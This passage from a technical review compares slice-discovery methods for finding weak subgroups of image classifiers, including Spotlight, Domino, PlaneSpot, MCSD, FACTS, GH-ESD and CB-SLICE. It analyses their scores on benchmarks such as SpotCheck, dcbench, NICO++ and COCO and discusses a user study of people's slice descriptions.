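| Domino | γ | 5: 0.48; **10: 0.72**; 15: 0.70; 20: 0.60 |
| PlaneSpot | w | 0: 0.57; **0.025: 0.95**; 0.05: 0.88; 0.1: 0.87 |
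| Barlow | Maximum depth of the tree | 3: 0.07; 7: 0.36; 9: 0.43; **11: 0.48** |

These differences are larger than most differences between methods. With a minimum weight of 0.04, Spotlight would fall from second place to about the level of Barlow.

Blindspot size explains much of Spotlight's pattern. Among images with squares, a blindspot defined by five values, including the square's presence, covers about 6% of the data, while one defined by seven covers about 1.6%. If each slice must hold roughly 4% of the data, a slice around the smaller blindspot can be at most 39% pure, far below the 80% that SpotCheck requires. If each slice instead holds 0.5%, ten slices together hold about 5% of the data, barely enough to cover one five-value blindspot.

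The settings 0.01 and 0.02 have the same average, but Plumb and colleagues found that they performed very differently on blindspots with five, six and seven values. A single classifier can have weak groups of several sizes, so even one model may have no best setting.

PlaneSpot needs very little information about errors. At the chosen value of w, the confidence coordinate is only a fortieth as wide as the map, but adding it raises the discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95. Models in SpotCheck fail on nearly every blindspot image, so confidence separates these images sharply from the others. Milder failures might need a different value of w.

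A developer with an ordinary classifier can't draw up such a table, because calculating a discovery rate requires already knowing the groups. Choosing the setting that returns the slices with the most errors would be a poor substitute, because it would favour a very small minimum weight in Spotlight or a very large γ in Domino, and both of those lowered the discovery rate. The SpotCheck scores therefore measure how well the methods can work after tuning on similar cases with known answers. Plumb and colleagues call tuning without such answers an open problem.

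Yu and colleagues offer one partial solution with their own method, MCSD (Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery).

### How MCSD works

MCSD searches directly for a set of images that has a high loss and whose members are close neighbours. It embeds the images, usually with CLIP, and links each one to its ten nearest neighbours. Let q_ij be 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. MCSD gives each image a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and solves

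maximise Σ_i w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij, subject to Σ_i w_i ≤ αn,

where ℓ_i is the classifier's loss on image i and n is the number of images. The first term rewards errors. The second counts the links that stay inside the slice, so it rewards compactness. The user chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two, and α, the maximum share of the data in the slice.

Yu and colleagues solve this with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and keep the αn images with the highest weights. They prove that, even when fractional weights are allowed, at least one best solution uses only weights of 0 and 1 under a mild condition, which is that the images can be ordered so that no two consecutive images are linked. To find another slice, they remove the first from the data and run the program again.

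With λ at 1, as in the dcbench experiments, links count for much more than errors. Assuming the usual cross-entropy loss, an isolated photo adds about 2.3 to the total if the classifier gave the right answer a 10% probability. A photo that the classifier got right with 95% confidence adds only 0.05 for its loss, but at least 10 more if all its nearest neighbours are in the slice. MCSD therefore accepts correctly classified images when they resemble the errors around them. That makes it less likely to return unrelated mistakes, or to make it look as if the classifier fails on a whole group when it fails on only a few members.

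The best solution always uses the full allowance of αn images, so if the weak group is smaller than that, MCSD fills the rest of the slice with other images. The compactness term also doesn't require the slice to be a single cluster. Two distant groups of 50 images, each linked only within itself, have as many internal links as one group of 100, so MCSD could merge separate failures just as the older methods do. A test on SpotCheck would show how often this happens, but Yu and colleagues did not run one.

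Yu and colleagues' procedure for choosing λ needs no slice labels, so a developer could use it too. They split the held-out data in two, run MCSD on one half and measure the resulting slice on the other. They then pick the λ that gives the most compact slice whose accuracy is at least 15 points below the overall figure. But the procedure scores MCSD on the quantity MCSD optimises, and they used it only in their case studies. They kept λ fixed on dcbench, so those results don't show whether the procedure would choose a value that recovers planted slices.

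### MCSD and its rivals on dcbench

Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three older methods on the 886 public dcbench cases. The table lists precision-at-10, then average precision, both in percent.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 / 40.3 | 61.1 / 52.4 | 60.6 / 38.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 / 29.9 | 52.5 / 37.7 | 51.7 / 31.3 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 / 28.9 | 28.7 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 22.7 |
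| PlaneSpot | 26.1 / 21.8 | 18.1 / 14.3 | 29.4 / 18.8 |

MCSD led by 9 to 11 points in precision-at-10. Its largest lead in average precision was nearly 15 points, on rare slices, so it ranked more of the examples in those slices near the top.

Part of that lead may come from an extra step. MCSD selects images from the validation set, but dcbench scores methods on a separate test set, so Yu and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise members of the slice from their embeddings and used it to rank the test images. This network doesn't use the test labels or the classifier's predictions, whereas the Domino software uses both to assign test images to slices. MCSD therefore had less information about the test set, but a trained network may also rank images better than a Gaussian does. Training the same kind of network on the other methods' slices would show how much it contributes.

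PlaneSpot's last place is surprising after its success on SpotCheck. Yu and colleagues ran the older methods on CLIP embeddings, while PlaneSpot was designed to use the classifier's own activations. The failures in dcbench are also much milder than in SpotCheck, so confidence is less useful for identifying which examples belong to a slice. Either difference could explain the result, as could an unsuitable value of w.

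A general weakness of the comparison is that Yu and colleagues report their settings for MCSD but not for the other methods. If they ran Domino with the software's default weights of 1, they tested a weaker version than the one in *Domino*. They also left out ConfusionSDM, although correlation slices make up 520 of the 886 cases and ConfusionSDM had already beaten Domino on these slices. It is therefore unclear whether MCSD's 47.4% is better than the result of simply listing the classifier's errors.

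MCSD is slower than the others, but not prohibitively so. On 16,811 images of people without blond hair, it took 171 seconds, compared with 26 for Domino, 45 for PlaneSpot and 93 for Spotlight.

### Whether the methods saw the slice labels

Yu and colleagues appear to be mistaken in describing the validation set's slice labels as an input to MCSD and its rivals. The Domino software takes embeddings, true labels and predicted probabilities. Spotlight needs only embeddings and losses, and PlaneSpot needs embeddings, true labels and confidences. None of the four methods has a step that could use slice labels.

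Slice labels could still have influenced the results through the choice of settings. Yu and colleagues fixed λ at 1 for every dcbench case and set α to 5% of the validation set if it had fewer than 5,000 images, and to 1% otherwise. They say that α came from experience but don't explain their choice of λ. If they had tried several values and kept the one with the highest precision, MCSD would have had an advantage that no developer could reproduce. Choosing a single value for all 886 cases would give less of an advantage than tuning each case separately, but Spotlight's results on SpotCheck show how much even one setting can matter.

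## Recovery of known groups on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Researchers tested slice discovery on Waterbirds and CelebA before dcbench and SpotCheck existed. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues used both datasets to test GEORGE, which clusters the classifier's activations separately for each class. The usual CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the minority group is blond men, who make up about 6% of the blond people in the training set.

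Later papers report much higher scores on the same groups, including some perfect scores. Better methods explain part of the increase, but the papers also differ in the images they score, the classifiers they examine and the number of slices they allow.

### GEORGE on Waterbirds and CelebA

Sohoni and colleagues trained each classifier several times and looked for the cluster that best matched each minority group. The table gives levels of precision and recall that the best-matching cluster reached in every run, measured on the training images.

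| Minority group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, with BiT embeddings | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Plumb and colleagues cited this precision of 0.14, or one image in seven, when they argued for a strict precision threshold. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women, so a cluster with this precision and recall would contain about 1,220 of the men among some 8,700 images. A developer who looked at ten of those images would see one or two men and would probably not suspect that sex mattered.

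GEORGE's own features put most of the blond men in one cluster, but separating them from the women took embeddings from an outside network, BiT, which was pretrained on photographs. With those embeddings, about 940 of the cluster's roughly 1,010 images would be of men.

Even the diluted clusters revealed a serious problem. The classifier's accuracy on CelebA was 95.7% overall but 56.7% on the worst cluster. The cluster understated the problem, because accuracy on the true worst group was 40.3%.

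Sohoni and colleagues then retrained the classifier with group DRO, using the clusters in place of group labels. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 53.7% with GEORGE's usual clusters and to 87.3% with the BiT clusters, close to the 89.3% with the true labels. But BiT did worse than the classifier's activations on their other datasets, including Waterbirds.

### How FACTS exaggerates a bias before looking for it

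GEORGE uses the classifier as it is, while *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) trains a second classifier that relies more heavily on the spurious attribute, because an ordinary network can also learn the rare examples, which hides its bias. On the training images of one of the paper's datasets, the ordinary network's accuracy was only 0.1 points lower on images that broke the usual pairing of class and spurious attribute than on images that followed it.

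FACTS widens this gap by strongly penalizing large weights. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that such a penalty reduces worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Under the penalty, the network can learn only a simple rule, such as "grass means bird". In the same dataset, the gap rose to 23 points.

FACTS chooses the size of the penalty without group labels. It trains a network with each of five values and keeps each network at the point where its training accuracy peaks. It then measures how much the network's probability for the correct label varies within each class. A network that relies on grass gives the correct label a probability near 1 for most birds on grass and near 0 for many others. FACTS picks the penalty with the largest average variance.

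Next, it fits a separate mixture model to each class by maximising

Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j = 1) · P(z_i | S_j = 1) · P(b_i | S_j = 1)^α.

Here z_i is the image's CLIP embedding, b_i is the vector of the biased network's class scores, and α sets the weight of those scores. Domino's mixture model uses only the predicted label, which doesn't show how close the other classes' scores were. FACTS fits 36 slices per class and ranks them by accuracy.

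The slices describe what misleads the biased network, which may not mislead the classifier a developer intends to use. Yenamandra and colleagues accept this because they want to find rare groups that a network may have memorised without learning to recognise. A developer looking for actual failures would have to check their own classifier's accuracy on every returned slice.

### Thirty minority groups in NICO++

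NICO++ is a collection of photographs of animals, plants and vehicles in labelled contexts. Yenamandra and colleagues merged its categories into six classes and paired each class with one context:

| Class | Usual context |
|---|---|
| Mammals | Rock |
| Birds | Grass |
| Plants | Dim lighting |
| Land vehicles | Autumn |
| Boats and ships | Water |
| Aircraft | Outdoor |

The NICO++ benchmark has three versions, in which roughly 75%, 90% or 95% of the images in each context come from its paired class. The 90% version has 1,280 training images of birds on grass and 24 of each other class on grass. The groups to find are the 30 unusual combinations of class and context. Some are extremely rare. For example, the training set has only 12 birds in dim lighting, and the 80/20 split between training and validation would leave about three for FACTS to cluster.

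The test set has 50 images of every combination, whichever version the classifier was trained on. The table gives precision-at-10. Zhang and colleagues copied the scores for Failure Directions, Domino and FACTS from Yenamandra and colleagues. They added scores for their own method, GH-ESD, and for LADDER, an earlier method that also describes failures in words.

| Method | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% | CelebA | Waterbirds |
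|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FACTS | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LADDER | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Domino | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Failure Directions | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Failure Directions trains a linear classifier for each class to predict which images the network gets wrong, and ranks the images by the classifier's output. It returns one list per class, so five planted groups share the same ten places, and even a perfect list would average only 0.20. Its score of 0.19 therefore reflects its inability to sort images into groups, and is little evidence of how well it recognises minority images.

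Domino can return several slices per class, so its low scores are more informative. But FACTS differs from Domino in several ways at once, and Yenamandra and colleagues don't say how many slices Domino returned. Their tests of altered versions of FACTS on the 95% dataset are a better guide to what helped:

| Version of FACTS | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.62 |
| Without CLIP embeddings | 0.58 |
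| With the predicted label in place of the class scores | 0.38 |
| With class scores from an ordinary network | 0.36 |

FACTS recovered the groups mainly from the biased network's class scores, and CLIP helped little, probably in part because of the dataset's design. Each context belongs to one class, so a network that relies on context gives a mammal in water a high score for "boats and ships" and a mammal on grass a high score for "birds". Its six scores therefore nearly identify the context. If two contexts usually went with the same class, the scores might not distinguish them, and FACTS would have to depend more on CLIP.

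A large number of slices also raises the score. Each planted group makes up a sixth of its class in the test set. If a method drew 36 random, independent slices of ten images from each class, its best match to a planted group would score about 0.44 on average. The weaker versions of FACTS scored less than that, so the estimate is too high for the actual slices. Those slices may overlap or contain too few images, since 300 test images across 36 slices is about eight per slice.

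FACTS and Domino both miss much of each group. Yenamandra and colleagues measured recall by counting how many of a group's 50 members appeared among the 50 highest-ranked images in the best-matching slice. Average recall was 34% for FACTS and 15% for Domino, compared with about 17% for 50 images drawn at random from the right class.

### GH-ESD had a list of the contexts

Zhang and colleagues report the highest score in two of the three NICO++ versions. In the 90% version, a variant of FACTS called ViG-FACTS scored slightly higher, 0.67 against 0.66.

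GH-ESD's scores are hard to compare with those of FACTS and Domino because only GH-ESD received hints about the groups. It uses a language model to suggest reasons why a classifier might fail. The prompt for NICO++ listed all six contexts, so GH-ESD mainly had to recognise them in the images. The prompt for Waterbirds included the fact that the dataset's makers had moved the birds onto different backgrounds.

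Further tests are consistent with that interpretation. Replacing the language model that proposes the failures changed the score on the 95% version by at most 0.02. Replacing the vision-language model that matches images to descriptions lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.51 with SigLIP and raised it to 0.71 with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models already know enough about vision tasks to propose good hypotheses. A prompt without the list of contexts would test that claim.

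A method could also recognise every context and still lose points, because some labels overlap. A photo of a bear on a rock is usually an outdoor photo too, but NICO++ gives it only one of the two labels. A slice of "mammals outdoors" could therefore contain many images that fit the description but still count as mistakes.

### CB-SLICE and its four datasets

CB-SLICE needs a concept-bottleneck model, which classifies images through a set of yes-or-no concepts. On Waterbirds, the network predicts 112 features of the bird and four kinds of background, and a single linear layer predicts the class from these. Konforti and colleagues estimate how much setting each concept to yes or no would change the prediction. For each class, they keep the ten concepts with the largest average effect on misclassified images and cluster those images by the network's confidence in these concepts.

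They tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and MNIST-Sum. MetaShift contains ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. Its training set has 745 indoor cats and 150 outdoor cats, and the numbers are reversed for dogs, so the planted groups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, their dataset of paired digits, the groups are the uncoloured pairs of 1s and the rare pairs of 2s.

Their version of CelebA has a different task, telling men from women. One planted group is blond men. They describe the other as women with heavy makeup, but they report that the classifier was right on 98% of women with lipstick and 68% of women without it, so the group that fails is presumably women without makeup.

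The table gives precision-at-10, then MGF, the precision over the whole matched slice. All scores are for a concept-bottleneck model whose two parts Konforti and colleagues trained one after the other.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
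| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so the fairest comparison would be with a plain list of the errors in each class. Konforti and colleagues did not test one, but the group sizes and accuracies they report are enough to estimate its precision. On Waterbirds, their classifier would misclassify about 28 landbirds on water and about three on land, so 91% of the misclassified landbirds belong to a planted group. The share is 27% for waterbirds, which makes the average precision 0.59. The same calculation gives about 0.61 for MetaShift and 0.66 for MNIST-Sum.

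CB-SLICE beats these figures by about 0.2 to 0.3, so its clustering contributes something. Domino beats them by 0.13 on Waterbirds and 0.09 on MetaShift, but is well below them on MNIST-Sum.

HiBug2's scores depend on how Konforti and colleagues adapted it. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a multimodal model to tag images with attributes such as pose, background and lighting, then searches for combinations of tags on which accuracy is low. Adding a tag to a combination can't increase the number of images it covers, so once a combination covers fewer than ten images, the search can skip every longer combination that contains it.

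Konforti and colleagues replaced HiBug2's automatic tags with the true concept labels, which should have helped. But they also searched all classes together, because slices within a single class were too small to score. A combination such as "forest background" then covers mostly landbirds, so HiBug2 can isolate waterbirds on land only if the bird's features reveal its class.

On MNIST-Sum, HiBug2 seems to have been unable to select images by the absence of a concept. All images with two 2s belong to a planted group, but only 25 of the 250 with two 1s do, because the rest are red. A method that could select images with two 1s but couldn't exclude red ones would have an average precision of 0.55, which is almost exactly HiBug2's MGF.

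The concept-bottleneck model created some of the failures that CB-SLICE found. An ordinary network was 95.6% accurate on blond men in the CelebA task and 75.0% accurate on waterbirds on land, compared with 76.9% and 47.7% for the concept-bottleneck model. A developer who trained such a model only to find slices could therefore find problems that the original classifier did not have. Konforti and colleagues defend using a separate model for analysis as increasingly common, and FACTS deliberately does the same.

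### Why Domino and GEORGE get different scores in different papers

Domino scores 1.0 on Waterbirds in one paper and between 0.53 and 0.72 in another:

| Method and dataset | Paper | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, Waterbirds | Yenamandra and colleagues | Precision-at-10 | 1.0 |
| Domino, Waterbirds | Konforti and colleagues | Precision-at-10 | 0.53–0.72 |
| Domino, CelebA | Yenamandra and colleagues | Precision-at-10 | 0.9 |
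| Domino, CelebA | Konforti and colleagues | Precision-at-10 | 0.61–0.64 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Sohoni and colleagues | Precision of the best cluster | 0.19 and 0.33 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Konforti and colleagues | MGF | 0.08–0.15 |

For Domino on Waterbirds, the choice of images is probably the main cause. Yenamandra and colleagues scored the methods on the original, balanced test set, where ten random waterbirds would include about five from the planted group and the best of 36 random slices of ten would average 0.82. In the resampled validation set that Konforti and colleagues used, ten random waterbirds would usually include one or none.

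The number of slices may have widened the gap. Konforti and colleagues let Domino return four slices on Waterbirds, a number they chose with the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are and does not account for errors. Domino's usual 25 slices would have given it more chances at a good match.

Domino's scores also varied with the classifier in Konforti and colleagues' experiments. It scored 0.53 when the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land was 75%, 0.62 at 64% and 0.72 at 48%. A more severe failure should be easier to find, but three classifiers are too few to establish a trend. Replacing the classifiers' ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121, another standard image network, lowered Domino's scores to between 0.42 and 0.56.

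The CelebA scores aren't comparable, because the papers use different tasks. Blond men make up 6% of blond people in the validation set but only 2% of men, so they are rarer within their class when the task is to recognise sex than when it is to recognise blond hair. The ordinary network also has no serious weakness on Konforti and colleagues' planted groups. Its accuracy was 95.6% on blond men and 98.9% on other men, and the gap for women without lipstick was about 5 points. Both gaps are too small to pass Domino's ten-point check, yet Domino scored 0.61 on this network with every image from outside these groups counted as a mistake.

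The difference for GEORGE has several possible causes. Sohoni and colleagues measured precision on training images and picked the cluster that best matched the group as a whole, while Konforti and colleagues used validation images and picked the cluster whose top ten images best matched the group. Sohoni and colleagues also found that standard clustering often missed small groups, so they split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and then discarded the spurious ones. Konforti and colleagues report only four to six slices for GEORGE on Waterbirds, which may have left the rare birds inside larger clusters.

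### How much a few groups can establish

Waterbirds, MetaShift and MNIST-Sum have two planted groups each, and CelebA's hair-colour task has one. On the CelebA task, GH-ESD scores 1.0 and Domino and FACTS each score 0.9, a difference of one image in a list of ten.

Luck also matters more when there are few groups. A method that could find 60% of all failures of this kind would still find both groups in a two-group dataset 36% of the time, if its successes were independent. Konforti and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, which measures how much the results vary between runs on the same groups, but not how much they would vary on other failures. Differences between datasets give some idea of that variation. GEORGE beat Domino by 0.13 on MetaShift and lost to it by 0.27 on MNIST-Sum.

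Waterbirds can still reveal when a method misses an obvious bias. Spotlight scored 0.05 there, which is a reason to doubt it, at least with the two or three slices it returned. A perfect score is less informative because each class has only one minority group, so a method never has to separate two failures within a class. Domino scored 1.0 on Waterbirds but 0.27 on NICO++, which suggests that this limitation matters a lot.

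The 30 groups in NICO++ provide more evidence, but they are all combinations of the same six classes and six contexts. A method that represents water badly will probably do badly on all five groups that involve water. All 30 groups also share one cause, a misleading correlation, so they provide no evidence about mislabelled groups.

Researchers have written about waterbirds on land and blond men for years, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of these failures. GH-ESD, which uses a language model, could then propose the right failure for a famous dataset but miss a similar one in a developer's own data.

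Methods with equal scores can also differ greatly in usefulness. Domino and FACTS both have a precision-at-10 of 0.9 on CelebA. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the classifier using each method's slices, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% with Domino's slices and 60.0% with those from FACTS. The retraining procedure ranked every image by how well it fitted any of the slices, so it depended on far more than the ten images used to compute the score.

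## Whether benchmark results carry over to photographs and to human users

A developer who chooses a slice discovery method by its benchmark score assumes that the method will perform similarly on other images and that it will help people find failures that nobody planted. Plumb and colleagues tested the first assumption by repeating their SpotCheck experiment on photographs, and Johnson and colleagues tested the second with human participants.

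### Planting failures in COCO

COCO lists the objects in each photo, so researchers can define slices such as "elephants with people". Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and gave each classifier one to three blindspots. Broad blindspots covered one kind of object, such as zebras. Narrow ones also required a second object to be present or absent, as in "bicycles without backpacks". To keep blindspots from overlapping, the researchers removed photos with two kinds of target object, such as a dog and a cat.

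As in SpotCheck, they planted the failures by mislabelling every blindspot image in the training data. They kept only the 65 of 90 test cases in which the classifier detected the target at least 20 percentage points less often inside each blindspot than outside it.

| Blindspots planted | Cases kept | Narrow blindspots among those learned |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26 of 30 | 54% |
| Two | 20 of 30 | 47% |
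| Three | 19 of 30 | 40% |

Cases with more blindspots failed more often, as expected, since a single unlearned blindspot disqualifies a case. The filter also changed the mix of broad and narrow blindspots. The researchers had chosen both kinds with equal probability, but in cases with three blindspots, most of those the classifier learned were broad. Plumb and colleagues warn that this favours methods that are good at finding broad blindspots.

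The filter may also have biased the results towards PlaneSpot and Spotlight. Both use the classifier's own features, and mislabelling probably works best when those features keep the blindspot separate.

The researchers built two more sets of cases to study the number and breadth of blindspots separately. One had 82 cases with only broad blindspots. The other had 70 cases with a single blindspot each, 48 narrow and 22 broad.

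### Results on COCO and OpenImages

Because photographs are harder, Plumb and colleagues lowered the precision and recall thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. They also ran a smaller test on OpenImages, another large photo collection, with a recall threshold of 0.3. The table gives the average discovery rates, which have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05.

| Method | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.48 | 0.61 |
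| Domino | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On COCO, every method did much worse than on the rendered shapes, even with the easier thresholds. PlaneSpot's score fell from 0.88 to 0.48 and Spotlight's from 0.79 to 0.14. Plumb and colleagues caution against treating a SpotCheck score as an estimate of the discovery rate on realistic images.

Flaws in the methods may not explain all of the drop. The classifiers probably had natural weaknesses too, and methods got no credit for finding those. The researchers also could not tune the methods for each case. Spotlight is especially sensitive to its minimum weight, so a poor setting could explain part of its steep drop.

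The ranking also changed. Domino overtook Spotlight, partly because Domino's CLIP embedding suits photographs better than shapes. PlaneSpot stayed first, but its lead over Domino is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, if the two results are independent. The lead also depends on the mix of blindspots tested. Domino found single broad blindspots more often, PlaneSpot found more blindspots when a classifier had several broad ones, and the two did about equally well on single narrow ones. A developer whose classifier has one broad blindspot might therefore do better with Domino.

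The OpenImages test used 8,000 photos of birds and 8,000 of other animals. The classifier had to recognise birds, and each blindspot was a whole kind of bird, such as chickens. Scores were higher than on COCO, but the two sets are hard to compare because all the OpenImages blindspots were broad and a method needed to return only 30% of a blindspot's images. The top three methods scored within 0.05 of each other, so the test supports little more than the conclusion that Barlow ranks last.

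Two trends from SpotCheck carried over to COCO. The methods generally found a smaller share of the blindspots when there were more of them, and all four had more trouble with narrow blindspots than with broad ones. As in SpotCheck, narrow blindspots may be harder to find either because their definitions are longer or because they contain fewer images. The benefit of PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map also carried over. Its discovery rate on COCO was 0.48 with scvis or t-SNE, compared with 0.33 with PCA.

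These experiments changed the images but kept the cause of failure the same. They are good evidence that the two trends do not depend on coloured shapes, but weaker evidence about failures that arise without mislabelling. PlaneSpot came last on dcbench, where it ran on CLIP embeddings and where rare groups and misleading correlations account for most of the failures.

### Natural failures have less distinct edges

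Plumb and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of classifiers without planted blindspots. One of these classifiers detected baseball gloves in COCO and performed poorly on gloves worn away from a baseball field. Its confidence fell gradually towards the region of the map containing those photos, and was also low on nearby photos, nearly all of which showed a field. A mislabelled blindspot in SpotCheck has a much sharper edge, so a clustering method that does well on SpotCheck may have trouble locating the edge of a natural slice.

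The cause of a natural failure can also be unclear. A cup detector did badly on cups without dining tables. It may have relied on tables as a misleading cue, but some of those cups were also in photos of sports stadiums, where they may have been only a few pixels wide. A method that returned "very small cups" could be closer to the real cause than the label "no dining table" and still score poorly because it didn't match that label.

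### Naming a slice

People need to describe a slice in words before they can collect more data or warn others about a failure. Domino suggests phrases automatically. Its first phrase was right for 35% to 41% of planted slices in photographs, depending on the type of failure, and its top ten included the right phrase for about half.

The planted slices were well suited to this test. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues filled the gap in "a photo of …" with each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. The planted slices were ImageNet categories, which often have one-word names, and synonyms also counted as correct. Domino could not have produced a description such as "broccoli on pizza" from that list. For CelebA, they used about thirty templates and had a language model fill the gaps, which allowed more specific phrases.

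A slice can have the correct name and still be inaccurate. When Eyuboglu and colleagues chose correlation slices to illustrate, only 45 settings had both the exact name among the top five phrases and a precision-at-25 above 0.8. If the naming test covered the same 520 settings, Domino's first phrase was right in about 213 of them. Synonyms may account for part of the difference, but Domino seems to have often named a slice correctly without isolating its images. Since the name comes from an average of the image vectors, a slice in which only half the people wear glasses could still be named "glasses".

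A correct name for a planted slice also correctly describes where the classifier fails, because the benchmark's builders checked that it fails there. With an ordinary classifier, no one has checked this in advance, so someone has to test the description on new images.

### Testing people's descriptions on new photos

Johnson and colleagues ran such a test with a classifier that had only natural failures. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO to detect five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they ran Domino and PlaneSpot on all the test photos that contained it, whether or not the classifier had detected it, and took the top four slices from each method. As a baseline, they made four more slices from randomly chosen misclassified photos, to imitate a developer looking through the errors.

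The 15 participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. For each slice, participants looked at 20 photos with the classifier's errors marked and described a group on which the classifier seemed to do badly. They then selected the photos that fit the description and rated how hard it was to write. Each slice received descriptions from three different participants, for a total of 180.

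To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find the 80 photos that best matched it, then inspected them and kept up to 40 that fitted. They compared the classifier's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 photos that CLIP retrieved using only the object's name. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching photos. They found at least 15 matching photos for 136 of the descriptions and left out the other descriptions.

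By this measure, 35% of the descriptions based on random errors were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random-error baseline was statistically significant. Because Domino's lead over PlaneSpot was not quite significant (p = 0.06), the study does not establish that the ranking on planted COCO failures reverses for natural ones, but it does give developers a reason not to rely on that ranking.

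The percentages depend on how the researchers checked the descriptions. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical views of an object. The classifier recognised broccoli in 88% of the comparison photos but in only 58% of all test photos containing it. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, first comparing the matching photos with all photos of the object, and then also changing the search to favour photos that fit the full description better than the object's name alone.

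| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all photos of the object | With the changed search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order is the same in every column, and Domino's advantage over random errors is always significant. The claim that Domino helps is therefore much better supported than any particular success rate.

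The results are still less certain than one might expect from 136 descriptions, because the descriptions come from one classifier, five kinds of object and only 20 slices per source, and three people's descriptions of the same slice are not independent. Using CLIP for the check may also have favoured Domino, which uses CLIP to find slices, although the researchers confirmed by eye that the retrieved photos fitted the descriptions. They also had to leave out more descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot than from the baseline, probably because those descriptions were more specific and fewer photos matched them, which would make the study weaker evidence about rare groups.

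### Why coherent slices misled people

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photos, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of photos a description fitted was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices from the two methods.

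Johnson and colleagues suspect the same cause as in the earlier example of zebras with people. The methods look for errors, so they can fill a coherent slice with the few misclassified photos from a group.

Planted benchmarks give a method few chances to make this mistake. In SpotCheck, the classifier makes hardly any errors outside the blindspots, so a method has few errors it could group into a convincing but misleading slice. The classifier in the user study made many more, missing each of the five objects between 17% and 42% of the time. On dcbench, the classifiers also make errors outside the planted slice, but the usual score counts only the best match, so a misleading slice doesn't lower the score if another slice is accurate.

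Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. In an early pilot with free-form descriptions, some participants wrote combinations such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". This may be the same merging of separate failures that Plumb and colleagues measured in SpotCheck. Benchmarks that compare sets of images rely on the assumption that the right set will lead people to the right description, and the disagreement makes that assumption doubtful.

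Several participants asked to see photos beyond the 20 in the slice to check whether their description held. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should search specifically for counterexamples, such as photos that fit the description but that the classifier got right.

### Later user studies and tests on natural failures

More recent tools make such checks easier. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, which tries to find every example that fits a given description, so that a developer can measure accuracy on the whole group. The paper cites Johnson and colleagues' finding as a reason to separate this search from slice discovery. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an interactive tool for object detectors that lets users inspect slices and search for images in ordinary language.

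Chen and colleagues' user study of HiBug2 instead measured which tool people preferred. Participants used HiBug2 and its predecessor, HiBug, to look for errors in a classifier of bear species. They then compared the tools on the coherence of their slices, the range of attributes they covered, the insight they offered and the experience of using them. Participants judged slices partly by whether they matched their expectations of where the classifier would fail, so a plausible but false slice could do well on that criterion.

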